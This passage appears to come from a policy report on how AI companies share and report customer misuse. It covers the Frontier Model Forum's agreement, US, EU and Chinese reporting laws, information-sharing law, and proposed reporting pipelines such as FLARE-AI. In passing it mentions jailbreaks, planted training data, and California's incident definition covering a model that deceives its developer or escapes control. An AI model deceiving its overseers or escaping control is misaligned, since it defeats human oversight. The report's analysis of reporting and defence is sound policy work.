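OpenAI says it privately shared indicators with partners in all three cyber cases in its October 2025 report. It also exchanged information about scammers with Meta, which led to further investigation and account closures. In the Kenyan case, OpenAI's tip led Anthropic to a small political campaign, which shows that such exchanges can work for influence operations too. None of these descriptions includes the time between one company's discovery and its message to the other.

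Unless providers share their findings, a ban may barely interrupt an operation. After OpenAI banned the ChatGPT accounts of a network that probably came from China, the Philippine news site Philstar.com independently found part of the network still posting on X.

### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

The Frontier Model Forum is a non-profit that leading AI companies launched in 2023 and still support. Its six members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025 the Forum announced that all its members had signed a voluntary agreement to share information about risks from the most advanced models (*FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*).

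The agreement covers three kinds of information:

- Vulnerabilities and other exploitable flaws, such as jailbreaks or data that someone has planted to corrupt a model's training.
- Threats, which the Forum defines as threats of unauthorised access to models or manipulation of them. Members may share information about possible attackers, their methods and technical indicators.
- Capabilities of concern, meaning abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to develop a biological weapon or carrying out cyberattacks.

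The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update*, from February 2026, describes what its members built in the first year. They agreed on rules for handling each kind of information and set up a confidential way to exchange it, with protections for trade secrets and against breaches of competition law. They shared security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety procedures. They also used the arrangement to develop guidance and test data for prompts that could help either a legitimate scientist or someone planning a biological or cyber attack.

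The Forum says this information helped members make their models safer, but it doesn't say how many items they shared or describe any specific case. Its examples of what members shared all concern models and safeguards, not attackers. Chris Meserole, the Forum's executive director, told a congressional subcommittee in June that the channel also carries threat intelligence (*Testimony of Chris Meserole*, 2026). Outsiders can't tell whether a warning from one member has ever led another to ban someone.

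### Does the agreement cover ordinary misuse?

The Forum calls the agreement "narrowly scoped". It is meant for serious risks to national security and public safety, including chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats and advanced cyberattacks. The text of the agreement is not public, so the table uses the published definitions to show which examples of misuse from earlier cases the agreement would probably cover.

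| Finding | Within scope? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A jailbreak that works on several companies' models | Yes | It is a flaw in the models' safeguards |
| An attempt to make a virus more dangerous | Probably | It concerns a biological threat, though the definition of "threats" focuses on attacks on models |
| A hacker using stolen API keys | Probably | The hacker has unauthorised access to a model |
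| State hackers using an account they pay for | Perhaps | The attack may be an advanced cyber threat, but their access was authorised |
| A criminal writing ordinary phishing emails | Probably not | The crime is neither advanced nor an attack on the model |
| Dating fraud or fake news sites | Probably not | The Forum names neither fraud nor influence operations |

If a fraudster used a jailbreak, a member could share the jailbreak, because it is a flaw, but might have no clear basis for sharing the fraudster's email address.

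Fraud and propaganda may be outside the agreement, but members can still share information about them. Meta and OpenAI, for example, both belong to the Forum and exchanged information about scammers. OpenAI doesn't say that the exchange went through the Forum, and the companies could have arranged it directly if each knew whom to contact at the other.

The agreement also limits how recipients can use the information. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine permitted uses, such as detecting threats, testing models and improving safeguards. Members may profile attackers for security purposes, so a member could presumably look for a banned actor among its own customers. The list does not include warning victims. If a member learned from a competitor's tip that hackers were planning to attack a hospital,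 it might need the competitor's permission to warn the hospital, unless the agreement has an exception that the Forum has not described.

### Can outside researchers take part?

Outside researchers can't submit information directly to the Forum's channel or receive any from it. The Forum restricted sharing to member firms when it announced the agreement. In February 2026 it planned a trial with non-members, "starting with other frontier AI companies", and in May it was still working on this. It has also talked about building channels with governments and other groups "as needed", but has not announced one for security firms or independent investigators.

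A researcher could report an attacker to one member and hope that it told the others, but would probably never learn whether it had. Google might have an easier route for Mandiant's evidence because Google is a member, while a small firm with equally good evidence has no such connection.

Before the agreement, the Forum's early work included alerting researchers at member companies to OpenAI's threat reports and to jailbreaks that Anthropic had published. Anyone could read these publications, so the alerts helped by getting them to the right people quickly. The Forum could send the same kind of notice to outside researchers without revealing anything confidential.

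An actor can also move to a provider outside the Forum. OpenAI describes a group of Chinese-speaking hackers who asked ChatGPT how they could automate more of their phishing with DeepSeek's model. OpenAI couldn't confirm whether they went ahead. DeepSeek, xAI, Mistral and Alibaba aren't members. In late 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from AI, found no public evidence that xAI systematically shared information about incidents with other companies.

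### Sharing, reporting and response

In its May 2026 brief, the Forum argues that people confuse three activities. Information sharing is a continuing exchange of findings among companies, researchers and governments, usually before anything has gone wrong. Incident reporting is a formal notice to an authority after a particular event, and the law often requires it. Incident response is the urgent work of containing the damage and recovering.

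Suppose a provider notices several customers trying a new way to disguise requests for malware. Telling other providers about the disguise would be information sharing. If one customer then used the malware to shut down a power station, the provider might have to send a regulator an incident report. Closing the accounts and helping the power company find the malware would be incident response.

The Forum wants providers to share minor signals and near misses voluntarily. If a law required a report of every suspicious account, regulators might receive thousands of notices and overlook the few that mattered. Providers might also become reluctant to talk to one another, because admitting a problem in a private meeting could oblige them to report it. Very short deadlines could do similar harm if the authority expected a full explanation before anyone knew the cause.

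These are reasonable concerns, but the companies that support the Forum would also be subject to the extra duties. The weakness of a voluntary system is that a provider can keep an embarrassing signal to itself without anyone finding out. A law could limit the volume of reports by requiring full reports only for serious events and monthly totals for minor ones. That wouldn't help with urgent cases, but it would reveal changes in a company's figures.

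An outsider's misuse report doesn't fit neatly into the Forum's scheme. Like an incident report, it concerns a particular event, but it goes to a company that can act on it, and it may start the response. The Forum mentions outside help with incident response from lawyers, forensic specialists and government agencies, but it doesn't discuss the researcher who found the incident.

### When the law requires a report

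Most misuse doesn't trigger a report under the new American laws, because their thresholds are extremely high. European law is broader, and China's rules cover misuse by users directly.

| Law | Status in early December 2026 | Does customer misuse count? | Who receives the report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | In force | Possibly, if it leads to serious harm | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 2 to 15 days under the code |
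| California's SB 53 | In force | Only in catastrophic cases | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | Only in catastrophic cases | An office in the state's Department of Financial Services | 72 hours |
| China's 2023 rules on generative AI | In force | Yes | The relevant authorities | No set number of days |

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay. This duty has applied since August 2025, and under the Act's original timetable the European Commission gained the power to enforce it in August 2026. A serious incident is an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to one of several harms, including a death, serious damage to someone's health or to property, and serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.

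The word "indirectly" could extend the definition to cover customer misuse. If a criminal used a hosted model to write ransomware that shut down a hospital and a patient died, the model would have contributed indirectly to the death. But the provider might argue that there was no "incident or malfunction" in its model, because the model only wrote the code the customer requested. Fake news articles and dating fraud would be even harder to fit into the definition unless the provider could connect them to a serious harm.

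Companies can voluntarily sign the EU's code of practice to show that they comply with the Act. According to the Future of Life Institute, companies that sign the code's safety chapter must send a first report within 2 to 15 days, depending on how serious the incident is. They must then send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. They must also look for incidents in press coverage and research, and give users and other outsiders a clear way to report them. This is the closest these laws come to requiring companies to accept misuse reports, although it covers only serious incidents.

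California's law applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy, defines a "critical safety incident" that a developer must report. Two parts of the definition cover stolen model weights and loss of control, in both cases only if someone has died or been injured. Another covers a model that deceives its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. The part most relevant to customers covers actual harm from a "catastrophic risk".

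A risk counts as catastrophic only if a single incident threatens to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The model must also have given expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, escaped someone's control, or committed a cyberattack or certain other crimes "with no meaningful human oversight".

The attack on Mexican government agencies would almost certainly not have qualified. The attackers stole millions of records, but no one has reported deaths or a billion-dollar loss, and people were directing the models. The blocked request to make the chikungunya virus more dangerous wouldn't qualify either, because it caused no harm. Google described the exploit_agent system as working without a human, so it could meet the oversight condition, but it would also need to cause enough damage and use a model covered by the law.

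A California developer must report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the developer finds an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The public can also report incidents through a confidential portal linked from the office's California Cybersecurity Integration Center page. The form must include fields for the date, a short description, why the incident qualifies and whether it involved the developer's internal use of a model. The office must review developers' reports but may choose not to review the public's.

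The law exempts these reports from public records requests, and the office will publish only anonymous, combined information, starting in 2027. The office can pass reports to the federal government and state agencies. The reporting rules don't require the developer to warn victims or other providers.

But the law also requires frontier developers to publish a way to contact them when they release a new model. A general contact form may satisfy this requirement, but researchers can at least try to report misuse through it.

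New York uses nearly the same definitions but sets a shorter deadline. New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026) gives a developer 72 hours to report a critical safety incident after determining that one has happened or learning enough to reasonably believe so. It keeps California's 24-hour rule for imminent danger. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on March 27, 2026, according to a law firm's alert, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Under the bill text published by the New York State Senate, a large developer that fails to report can face a penalty of up to $1 million, or up to $3 million for a later violation.

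New York's RAISE Act isn't in force yet, but EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the state has already opened registration for large developers and announced an enforcement team. Illinois has also enacted a law with incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

China imposes a much broader duty on providers. Article 14 of its 2023 rules requires them to remove unlawful content and report misuse by users to the authorities. The Future of Life Institute points out that the rules mainly concern control of information, not catastrophic risks. Because Chinese law forbids a good deal of political speech, the duty to report could expose dissidents as well as fraudsters.

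### Legal cover for sharing

A provider may worry that sharing information will lead to lawsuits. If OpenAI wrongly told Anthropic that a customer was a criminal, the customer could lose accounts at both companies and might sue them both. The main American protection is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. According to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026), the act protects companies from liability, including under antitrust law, when they share indicators of a cyber threat with the federal government or each other.

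The law is in force in early December 2026, but its latest extension runs only to December 11, as DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*. The original ten-year term ended in September 2025, and Congress has since let the law lapse and renewed it for short periods. Starks (2026), in *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*, reported in November that 35 business groups wanted a ten-year renewal in the annual defence bill. Only the House version of the bill included one. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, has refused to support a long renewal without new limits on the government's contacts with social media companies about speech.

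The lapses may have done less damage than the business groups feared. Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that share threat intelligence, told Roll Call that he hadn't seen "too much change". But he thought the uncertainty might have discouraged organisations from starting to share or from sharing more. It could have the same effect on AI providers and security firms that don't yet have a sharing arrangement.

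Even while it is in force, the law covers only some kinds of misuse. Malware, attackers' servers and methods of getting around security controls fit its definitions fairly well, but propaganda doesn't because it isn't a threat to a computer system. The law also excludes conduct that only breaks a consumer service's terms, so a provider can't rely on the law just because a customer has violated the usage policy. Daniel thinks the existing definitions could cover much of what AI companies need, but would like Congress to add newer problems such as distillation attacks, in which someone copies a model's abilities by training another model on its answers.

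Antitrust law matters because providers are competitors. They can probably share a phishing site's domain with little legal risk. Agreeing that none of them will serve a particular reseller would be riskier, especially if the reseller had been undercutting their prices. It is safer to share the evidence and let each provider decide for itself whether to close the account. Meserole asked Congress for clear guidance on what companies can share under antitrust and export control law. He also wanted to know when the public could obtain information that companies had voluntarily given to government agencies.

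Privacy law also limits what providers can tell one another about a customer. European law allows companies to process personal data for legitimate purposes such as preventing fraud and protecting networks, but they must limit the processing to what is necessary and weigh it against the person's rights. In the United States, the Stored Communications Act restricts when some online services can disclose the contents of customers' messages, with exceptions for emergencies and for protecting the service. How far the Act applies to conversations with a chatbot is unsettled.

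The 2015 law also lets companies share threat indicators despite other laws, but they must first remove personal information that they know isn't directly related to the threat. A provider could share a criminal's malware and server addresses but leave out an innocent key owner's name. Deciding whether to share the prompts would be harder, because they might give another provider the best chance of finding the criminal but could also contain a victim's stolen files.

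## What would a formal reporting pipeline look like?

A formal pipeline would give investigators a standard form, a known place to send it and some assurance that the right companies would receive it. Several groups have proposed or built parts of one. Most of them started with flaws in models or vulnerabilities in software, so only some of what they designed works for reporting an attacker's account.

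### A standard report and a centre to forward it

In 2025, Longpre and 33 co-authors called for standard flaw reports, broader disclosure programmes with legal protection for researchers, and better ways to get each report to everyone it affects. *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, by Longpre and Appel, explains how these measures would work.

The standard report would name the system, give the relevant times, describe the flaw and how to reproduce it, and list the policies it violates. Tags would help the recipient decide what to deal with first. For flaws in a model's answers, the researcher would also state how often the bad answer appears, since a provider would treat a dangerous answer that appears in 400 of 1,000 attempts differently from one that appears in only two.

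Providers would accept reports about safety and trustworthiness as well as security. Researchers could report anonymously and stay in touch while the provider reproduced and fixed the flaw. Many companies offer only an email address, which Longpre and Appel consider inadequate. Providers would also promise not to take legal action unless there was evidence that a researcher had broken the programme's rules.

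A new Disclosure Coordination Center would then forward each report to the companies and agencies that could act on it, and eventually to the public. For sensitive flaws, it would set the publication date and handle requests for more time. The center could help because one product often involves several companies. If a travel company's chatbot leaked customers' bookings, the fault might be in the model, the cloud platform or the chatbot's own code, and the person who noticed the leak probably wouldn't know which.

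The centre is still a proposal, and somebody would have to pay for its staff. The staff could be very useful in misuse cases, for instance by removing one provider's API key from the copy of a report that goes to another provider, or by phoning a victim. But the standard report would first have to be changed to suit evidence about an attacker.

### How FLARE-AI works

FLARE-AI (2026), which Longpre also helped lead, implements the standard report and the forwarding in software. A researcher fills in one form, and the software turns it into a file and sends copies to the recipients the researcher chooses. A demonstration version is online, and the code is open source, so other organisations can adapt the questions.

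The form has eight steps. In the first, the researcher answers three yes/no questions:

1. Has the flaw already caused harm?
2. Could someone with bad intentions use it?
3. Does it involve child sexual abuse material, real or synthetic?

If the answer to the third question is yes, the software stops the normal submission and shows which authorities to contact. The other two answers determine whether the report is classified as a real-world incident, a security incident, a vulnerability or a hazard (a set of conditions that could lead to harm).

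The researcher then identifies the affected system and can add contact details. Later questions appear only if they are relevant, so someone who has ruled out malicious use won't see questions about an attacker's aims. Once the researcher selects a company's product, the software also shows links to that company's policies. Only 6 of up to 30 fields are required. The optional ones include steps for reproducing the flaw, evidence files, an identifier for the chat session and plans for publication.

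In the last step, the researcher downloads or sends the report. The file is in JSON-LD, a text format that labels each piece of information so other programs can interpret it. If the report names a model, for instance, the software can add that model's developer to the list of suggested recipients, and the developer's software can pass the report to the right team. FLARE-AI can also convert a report into the format that CERT/CC uses. It sends reports through programming interfaces or official email addresses and, by default, keeps no copy on its server.

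CERT/CC, MITRE, the AI Incident Database, Hugging Face, the OECD, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all helped develop it. Several have committed to connecting their systems to it. Reports should then reach those organisations, but the commitment doesn't oblige them to answer or act.

Security researchers who tried early versions of FLARE-AI found ambiguous terms and some questions with no "unknown" option, which the team then fixed. Longpre and colleagues have not yet measured whether it leads people to report more flaws or companies to repair them faster.

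### Sending a misuse report through FLARE-AI

A security firm helping a regional bus company after a break-in might find an OpenAI API key in the malware on the company's network. From logs on the attacker's server, the firm might also learn that the same person used Google's Gemini to write emails that tricked the company's staff.

The investigator would answer yes, yes and no to the opening questions, and FLARE-AI would probably class the report as a security incident. The investigator would select both companies' products and describe what happened. OpenAI and Google would each learn about the attack and the other's involvement from one submission, which is already better than filling in two unrelated forms.

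The first problem is the API key. If the investigator put it in the description or an evidence file, Google would receive a working key to somebody's OpenAI account, because the design gives developers the full technical details. The investigator could instead send two separate reports with different evidence, which would be safer but much less convenient.

FLARE-AI's privacy protections could also hinder an investigation. Its design includes an automatic scan for personal information in free text, which is sensible when a report mentions bystanders. But an attacker's email address is also personal information, and it might be the best clue to the account. If the software removed it, Google might find it much harder to identify the person who wrote the emails.

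The investigator would not fill in the steps for reproducing the flaw, because both models may have worked as intended. Under affected stakeholders, they could choose "organizations" and name the bus company in the text box beside it.

In the last step, the investigator would have to check the suggested recipients carefully. Because the attack had already caused harm, the software might suggest incident databases, some of which are public. Under the design, databases receive only the public parts of a report, but even a short entry about malware at a bus company could warn the attacker before either provider had closed an account. The investigator should leave the databases out until the providers have closed the accounts.

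OpenAI and Google would then receive the report at about the same time. OpenAI might be able to cancel the key within minutes. But if the key belonged to an innocent customer, or the account showed that the same malware was running at three other companies, somebody would still have to warn the customer or those companies, and FLARE-AI doesn't assign that job to anyone.

### What a misuse report should contain

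Investigators could enter most of the missing information in FLARE-AI as free text, but they might forget to include it, and it would be harder for a provider's software to use. The table lists the fields a form for reporting misuse would need.

| Field | Why it is needed | Closest match in FLARE-AI |
|---|---|---|
| API key, account name or email address | To find the account | Session identifier, or free text |
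| Time window, including the time zone | To search records before the provider deletes them | A single time |
| Exact prompts or responses | To confirm that the evidence and the account match | Evidence file |
| Which provider each piece of evidence concerns | To avoid giving one company another's key | List of affected systems |
| Known victims, and who has warned them | To see who still needs a warning | Affected stakeholders |
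| Whether the victim had authorised a test | To avoid banning a hired tester | Free text |
| How the sender got the evidence | To judge its reliability and any legal problems | Discovery method |
| Limits on sharing | To protect victims and the investigation | Publication plans |
| Best time to act | To let providers close linked accounts together | Free text |

The most urgent detail in a report is when the activity took place. OpenAI usually keeps API logs for up to 30 days, so the form could flag a report as urgent if the activity took place three weeks earlier. The date of discovery alone wouldn't be enough, because an investigator may discover an attack two months after it happened.

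The form could include a key without exposing it by replacing it with a hash, a fixed-length code calculated from the key. Every provider could hash the keys it has issued, and only the company that issued this one would find a match. Since API keys are long and random, a competitor couldn't work backwards from the hash to the key. This would also help an investigator who doesn't know which company a key belongs to. But the providers would have to agree on how to calculate the hash, and some may store their keys in a way that makes calculating it difficult.

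The form could use the Traffic Light Protocol to set limits on sharing. Security teams already use its labels on sensitive messages. Only the named recipients may see information marked red. They may pass amber information to people in their organisation and clients who need to know, and green information may circulate among other defenders. Anyone may publish information marked clear. The bus company's name could be amber and the attacker's server addresses green. In FLARE-AI, a researcher can state when they plan to publish, but Google can't tell from that whether it may show the addresses to another provider next week.

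### The sharing centre in the US AI Action Plan

The US government's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, called for an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center (AI-ISAC). Companies use ISACs to warn each other about threats. Banking, healthcare and other industries already have them, but this would be the first for a technology rather than an industry. The plan assigned the Department of Homeland Security to set it up with two other government bodies.

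According to Cybersecurity Dive, AI companies that joined the centre would probably exchange information about threats and brief the government, which could then alert businesses to new phishing methods, autonomous malware or vulnerabilities in models. If the centre worked this way, it would cover attackers as well as flaws, making it the closest of the American proposals to a pipeline for misuse.

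In February 2026, Nick Andersen, a senior CISA official, said that a draft memo on how to set up the government's AI-ISAC was still going around government departments, and he had no launch date. Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026) describes his update as an "ongoing policy dialogue". There is no sign that the centre has opened since. KTLA's *Artificial Intelligence Information Sharing & Analysis Center Launches, Kennedy Space Center* (2025) reports that an organisation also calling itself the AI-ISAC announced its launch in October 2025, but it appears to be a separate body. An investigator looking for the government's centre could easily contact the wrong one.

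IT-ISAC, the information technology industry's existing sharing centre, opposes building another. Its *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information* welcomes the plan's interest in sharing but prefers to use the centres that already exist. A bank that receives a convincing phishing email already knows where to report it, and may not be able to tell whether an AI model wrote it. Michael Daniel of the Cyber Threat Alliance made a similar point in CyberScoop's *White House details ‘Gold Eagle’ clearinghouse for AI cyber threats*, saying that AI-written phishing may turn out to be ordinary phishing or may be different enough to need new ways of sharing.

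The existing centres could handle the bank's warning to other banks, but they can't close an attacker's model account, so they would need a reliable contact at each provider. Arranging these contacts might cost less than setting up a new organisation, and the contacts could also receive reports from hospitals and energy companies.

### Other government channels

In July, the White House (2026) announced a different clearinghouse, Gold Eagle, under an executive order that President Trump signed on June 2. The Treasury, CISA and the Pentagon run it. It collects vulnerability reports from many industries, decides which are most urgent and helps coordinate fixes. The government created it out of concern that AI now finds software bugs faster than people can repair them.

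Investigators of misuse shouldn't send their logs to Gold Eagle. *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), by the law firm Wiley Rein, explains that Gold Eagle handles vulnerabilities discovered by AI, and that organisations should report active attacks through the existing channels. The bus company could therefore use Gold Eagle to report a bug that an AI tool found in its ticketing software, but not to report an attacker who used Gemini to trick its staff.

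Gold Eagle suggests how a misuse pipeline could begin. It publishes vulnerabilities through VINCE, a platform Carnegie Mellon University already ran for coordinated disclosure, and merges duplicate reports before anyone sends them to a software vendor. If four victims reported the same OpenAI account, a misuse pipeline could likewise combine their reports into one case.

CISA has had a voluntary process for AI incidents since January 2025. Its playbook for industry partners explains how they can share information about attacks on AI systems and what the agency does after receiving it (CISA, 2025). However, the playbook concentrates on incidents and vulnerabilities associated with AI systems, so it may not clearly cover a criminal who misuses a normal paid account.

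President Trump's AI task force may add new rules. *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the task force has a subcommittee on incident reporting and response. On November 12, task force members discussed standards for how AI developers report safety incidents and share security information. They also discussed how to get operators of critical infrastructure to report attacks without fear of legal consequences, according to *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (Reuters, 2026). They have not adopted a rule on either topic.

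These discussions could help connect the operators' evidence with the developers', but if each group had its own standards, somebody would still need to compare the reports. CISA would be an obvious candidate, but Geller (2026) reports in *As the White House touts its AI task force* that the agency has been missing from public discussions of the task force.

Companies may also hesitate to speak openly. The Department of Homeland Security has created a new council for discussing threats to infrastructure, but Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants* points out that it lacks the liability protection of the council it replaced. When a separate law protecting information sharing lapsed in September 2025, some companies said they would keep sharing and others declined to say, according to the think tank FDD (2026). A provider unsure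 of its protection could still cancel a stolen key, but might not tell anyone else about the thief.

### MITRE's incident sharing

MITRE, the non-profit that maintains the ATT&CK catalog, already accepts reports of AI incidents involving any company's systems. It launched the scheme in October 2024 with a group of companies. A company describes what happened to it, and MITRE removes identifying details before sharing the account with the others, so that the company can warn them about an attack without publicly admitting that it was a victim.

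The scheme belongs to ATLAS, MITRE's catalog of attacks on AI systems, so its reporting form is better suited to a company whose own chatbot was hijacked than to one attacked by someone who had used a chatbot. The form is also long, with 15 required fields by Longpre and colleagues' count. A security firm with a complete investigation could fill it in, but the bus company's two-person IT department might not be able to.

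Removing the identifying details also removes what a provider needs to close an account. Other companies could learn from an anonymous description of the attack on the bus company to look for malware that contacts OpenAI, but OpenAI couldn't use it to work out which key to cancel. MITRE would need to send OpenAI the key separately before anonymising the rest, and the investigator would need to know it had done this.

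### What the CyberTipline shows about mandatory reports

AI companies in the United States already have to report one kind of misuse. When an online provider learns of apparent child sexual abuse material on its service, federal law requires it to tell the CyberTipline, run by the non-profit National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC). The provider must also preserve the material for a year. NCMEC tries to work out where the child or the offender is and makes the report available to the police there. Members of the public can use the CyberTipline too.

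The system for reporting child sexual abuse material has a well-known place to send reports, a legal duty to report, a rule for saving evidence and staff who pass reports on, all of which other misuse reporting lacks. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) also gives companies digital fingerprints of known images, so that a second company can recognise an image the first one found.

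The system's main weakness is the volume of reports it receives. NCMEC received 36.2 million reports in 2023 and 20.5 million in 2024, and part of the drop came from combining reports about the same event. AI companies are sending more reports. OpenAI sent about 75,000 in the first half of 2025, up from fewer than 1,000 in the same months of 2024.

More reports don't necessarily lead to more children being rescued. Bloomberg reported that NCMEC received over a million reports connected with AI in 2025, most of them from Amazon, which had found child sexual abuse images while checking training data for its models. NCMEC could do very little with Amazon's reports because they didn't include where the images had come from. In 2024, researchers at the Stanford Internet Observatory found that police had too many CyberTipline reports to investigate and often couldn't tell which were urgent, partly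 because some reports lacked details.

A law that required providers to report every suspected hacker or fraudster would probably create worse problems. Software can match a known abuse image to its fingerprint, but a person has to judge whether a request to scan a network came from an attacker or a hired tester. A provider that faced a fine for missing an attacker but no penalty for reporting too many people would have a strong incentive to report both.

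The CyberTipline also mostly passes information from companies to the police, but in the bus company's case the security firm has to inform the provider first. A narrower law could require providers to accept such reports, save the matching records and confirm receipt. This would create far fewer reports than requiring providers to tell the government about every suspicious customer.

### Would these proposals fix the known problems?

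Investigators have struggled to find the right reporting channel, get a reply, learn which provider's model an attacker used, and get their findings passed on. The table compares how well each proposal would handle these problems in a misuse case.

| Proposal | Status in December 2026 | Finding the channel | Getting an answer | Identifying the provider | Passing findings on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
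| Disclosure Coordination Center | Proposed | Yes, if providers took part | Voluntary | Staff could help | Yes |
| FLARE-AI | Demonstration online | Mostly | Voluntary | No | To recipients the sender chooses |
| US government's AI-ISAC | Planned, no launch date | Depends on who may report | Undecided | Possibly, through its members | Yes, among members |
| MITRE's incident sharing | Running | Only if the investigator knows of it | Voluntary | No | Yes, without identifying details |
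| CyberTipline | Running | Yes, for child abuse material only | Varies | Usually unnecessary | Mostly to police |

FLARE-AI does the most to help people find a reporting channel. Besides its form, it has a page that lists 15 reporting systems and explains when to use each. A small security firm could use the page without waiting for anyone to join a new scheme. The firm would still need to know that FLARE-AI exists, and security firms don't routinely look to machine-learning researchers for reporting tools.

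None of the proposals ensures that a provider will respond to a report. FLARE-AI's design includes status updates from recipients, and Longpre and Appel want providers to stay in touch with researchers, but a provider could ignore both. A promise to confirm receipt might be enough for a start. If OpenAI and Google each agreed to do this within one working day for every misuse report, the security firm would at least know that someone had received the key.

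Identifying the provider is the hardest problem, because FLARE-AI's automatic routing relies on the sender to name the affected model. If a victim selects "unknown", the software can't suggest a developer. Sending the report to dozens of AI companies would probably reach the right one, but would also share the victim's private information with all the others. In the Hugging Face intrusion, the victim had published its account before anyone realised that OpenAI's own models were responsible, so a form that asked for the model's name wouldn't have helped.

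A pipeline could let victims ask AI providers whether they have records that match an attack. The victim would give a coordinator the attacker's server addresses, the times of the attack and perhaps a distinctive phrase from the malware. The coordinator would check that the victim was genuine and pass these details, but not any stolen files, to the providers. Each provider would search its records and tell the coordinator whether it found a match.

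Attackers would try to use such a service to find out whether anyone had noticed them, so the coordinator would need to verify who was asking. Thousands of customers might share one IP address at a large office or a VPN service, so a match on the address alone would prove little. A match on the address, the minute and an unusual phrase would be much stronger evidence. The search would fail if the attacker had run a model on their own hardware, and a provider that keeps no prompts might find nothing even if the attacker had used its model.

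A centre with staff can pass findings on more easily than software can. FLARE-AI sends copies only once, when the researcher submits the report. If Google discovered a week later that the attacker also had an account with Anthropic, the software wouldn't have a stored case to update. The Disclosure Coordination Center proposed in 2025, or a working AI-ISAC, could keep the case open and tell Anthropic.

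### Objections and replies

A pipeline that collected misuse reports would be a tempting target for attackers, because the reports would contain working keys. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge this danger for reports of unfixed flaws, and FLARE-AI reduces it by not storing reports. But a researcher who sends a report to six organisations creates six copies that could be stolen. For misuse, a better protection is for OpenAI to cancel the key first. A stolen report then couldn't give anyone access to the account, though it could still harm the victim.

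A pipeline that makes reporting easy will also make it easy to send worthless reports. Someone could have a model write 500 false accusations and send each of them to ten providers, leaving their staff with a total of 5,000 reports to read. Honest reports can pile up too. Security researchers who tested FLARE-AI warned that people might submit the same flaw many times with slightly different prompts, and suggested software that groups similar reports.

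A provider can automatically search its records for the API key or exact prompt cited in a misuse report before a person reads it. Reports with a match could go to the front of the queue, which would leave most invented reports at the back. However, a source who knows a great deal about a criminal group but has no key or prompt might wait a long time. Reports from investigators with a good record could also get priority, provided that newcomers had some way to build such a record.

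The burden on small companies is harder to avoid. Longpre and colleagues admit that large organisations can more easily connect their systems to FLARE-AI's machine-readable reports. OpenAI could pay people to answer reports every day, while a five-person company hosting an open-weight model might have nobody available on weekends. FLARE-AI can send reports by email, which takes the recipient little work to set up. A shared coordinator could also check reports for small hosts, much as CERT/CC helps software vendors. Exempting small hosts altogether would be risky because criminals would soon learn which companies didn't have to respond.

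Privacy advocates could reasonably object that a false accusation might spread from one provider to others. A security tester wrongly reported to OpenAI could lose accounts at Google and Anthropic the same day. To prevent this, a coordinator could ask each provider to examine its own records and make its own decision, rather than forward the first provider's ban. The coordinator should also tell the others if the first provider withdraws its accusation. A blacklist of names would be simpler to run, but mistakes on it would be much harder to correct.

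Some investigators would reasonably worry about governments reading their reports, since several of the operations that Anthropic has described served police forces or state hackers. If a researcher reported that a ministry was using a model to follow journalists, a pipeline that automatically copied that country's government would warn the people under investigation and might identify the researcher. In FLARE-AI, the researcher chooses which agencies to include. This is useful, but it only controls who receives the report at first, because a court could order a provider or coordinator to hand it over.

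Requiring providers to search too broadly would also raise a constitutional problem in the United States. Federal law requires companies to report child abuse material they find but doesn't require them to look for it. If the government ordered companies to search, courts might treat them as government agents and exclude evidence they found without a warrant. A law that made providers search all their customers' prompts for signs of hacking would raise the same problem. A duty to check one account after an outsider sends specific evidence would be much narrower, but courts might still have to decide whether the provider was acting for the government.
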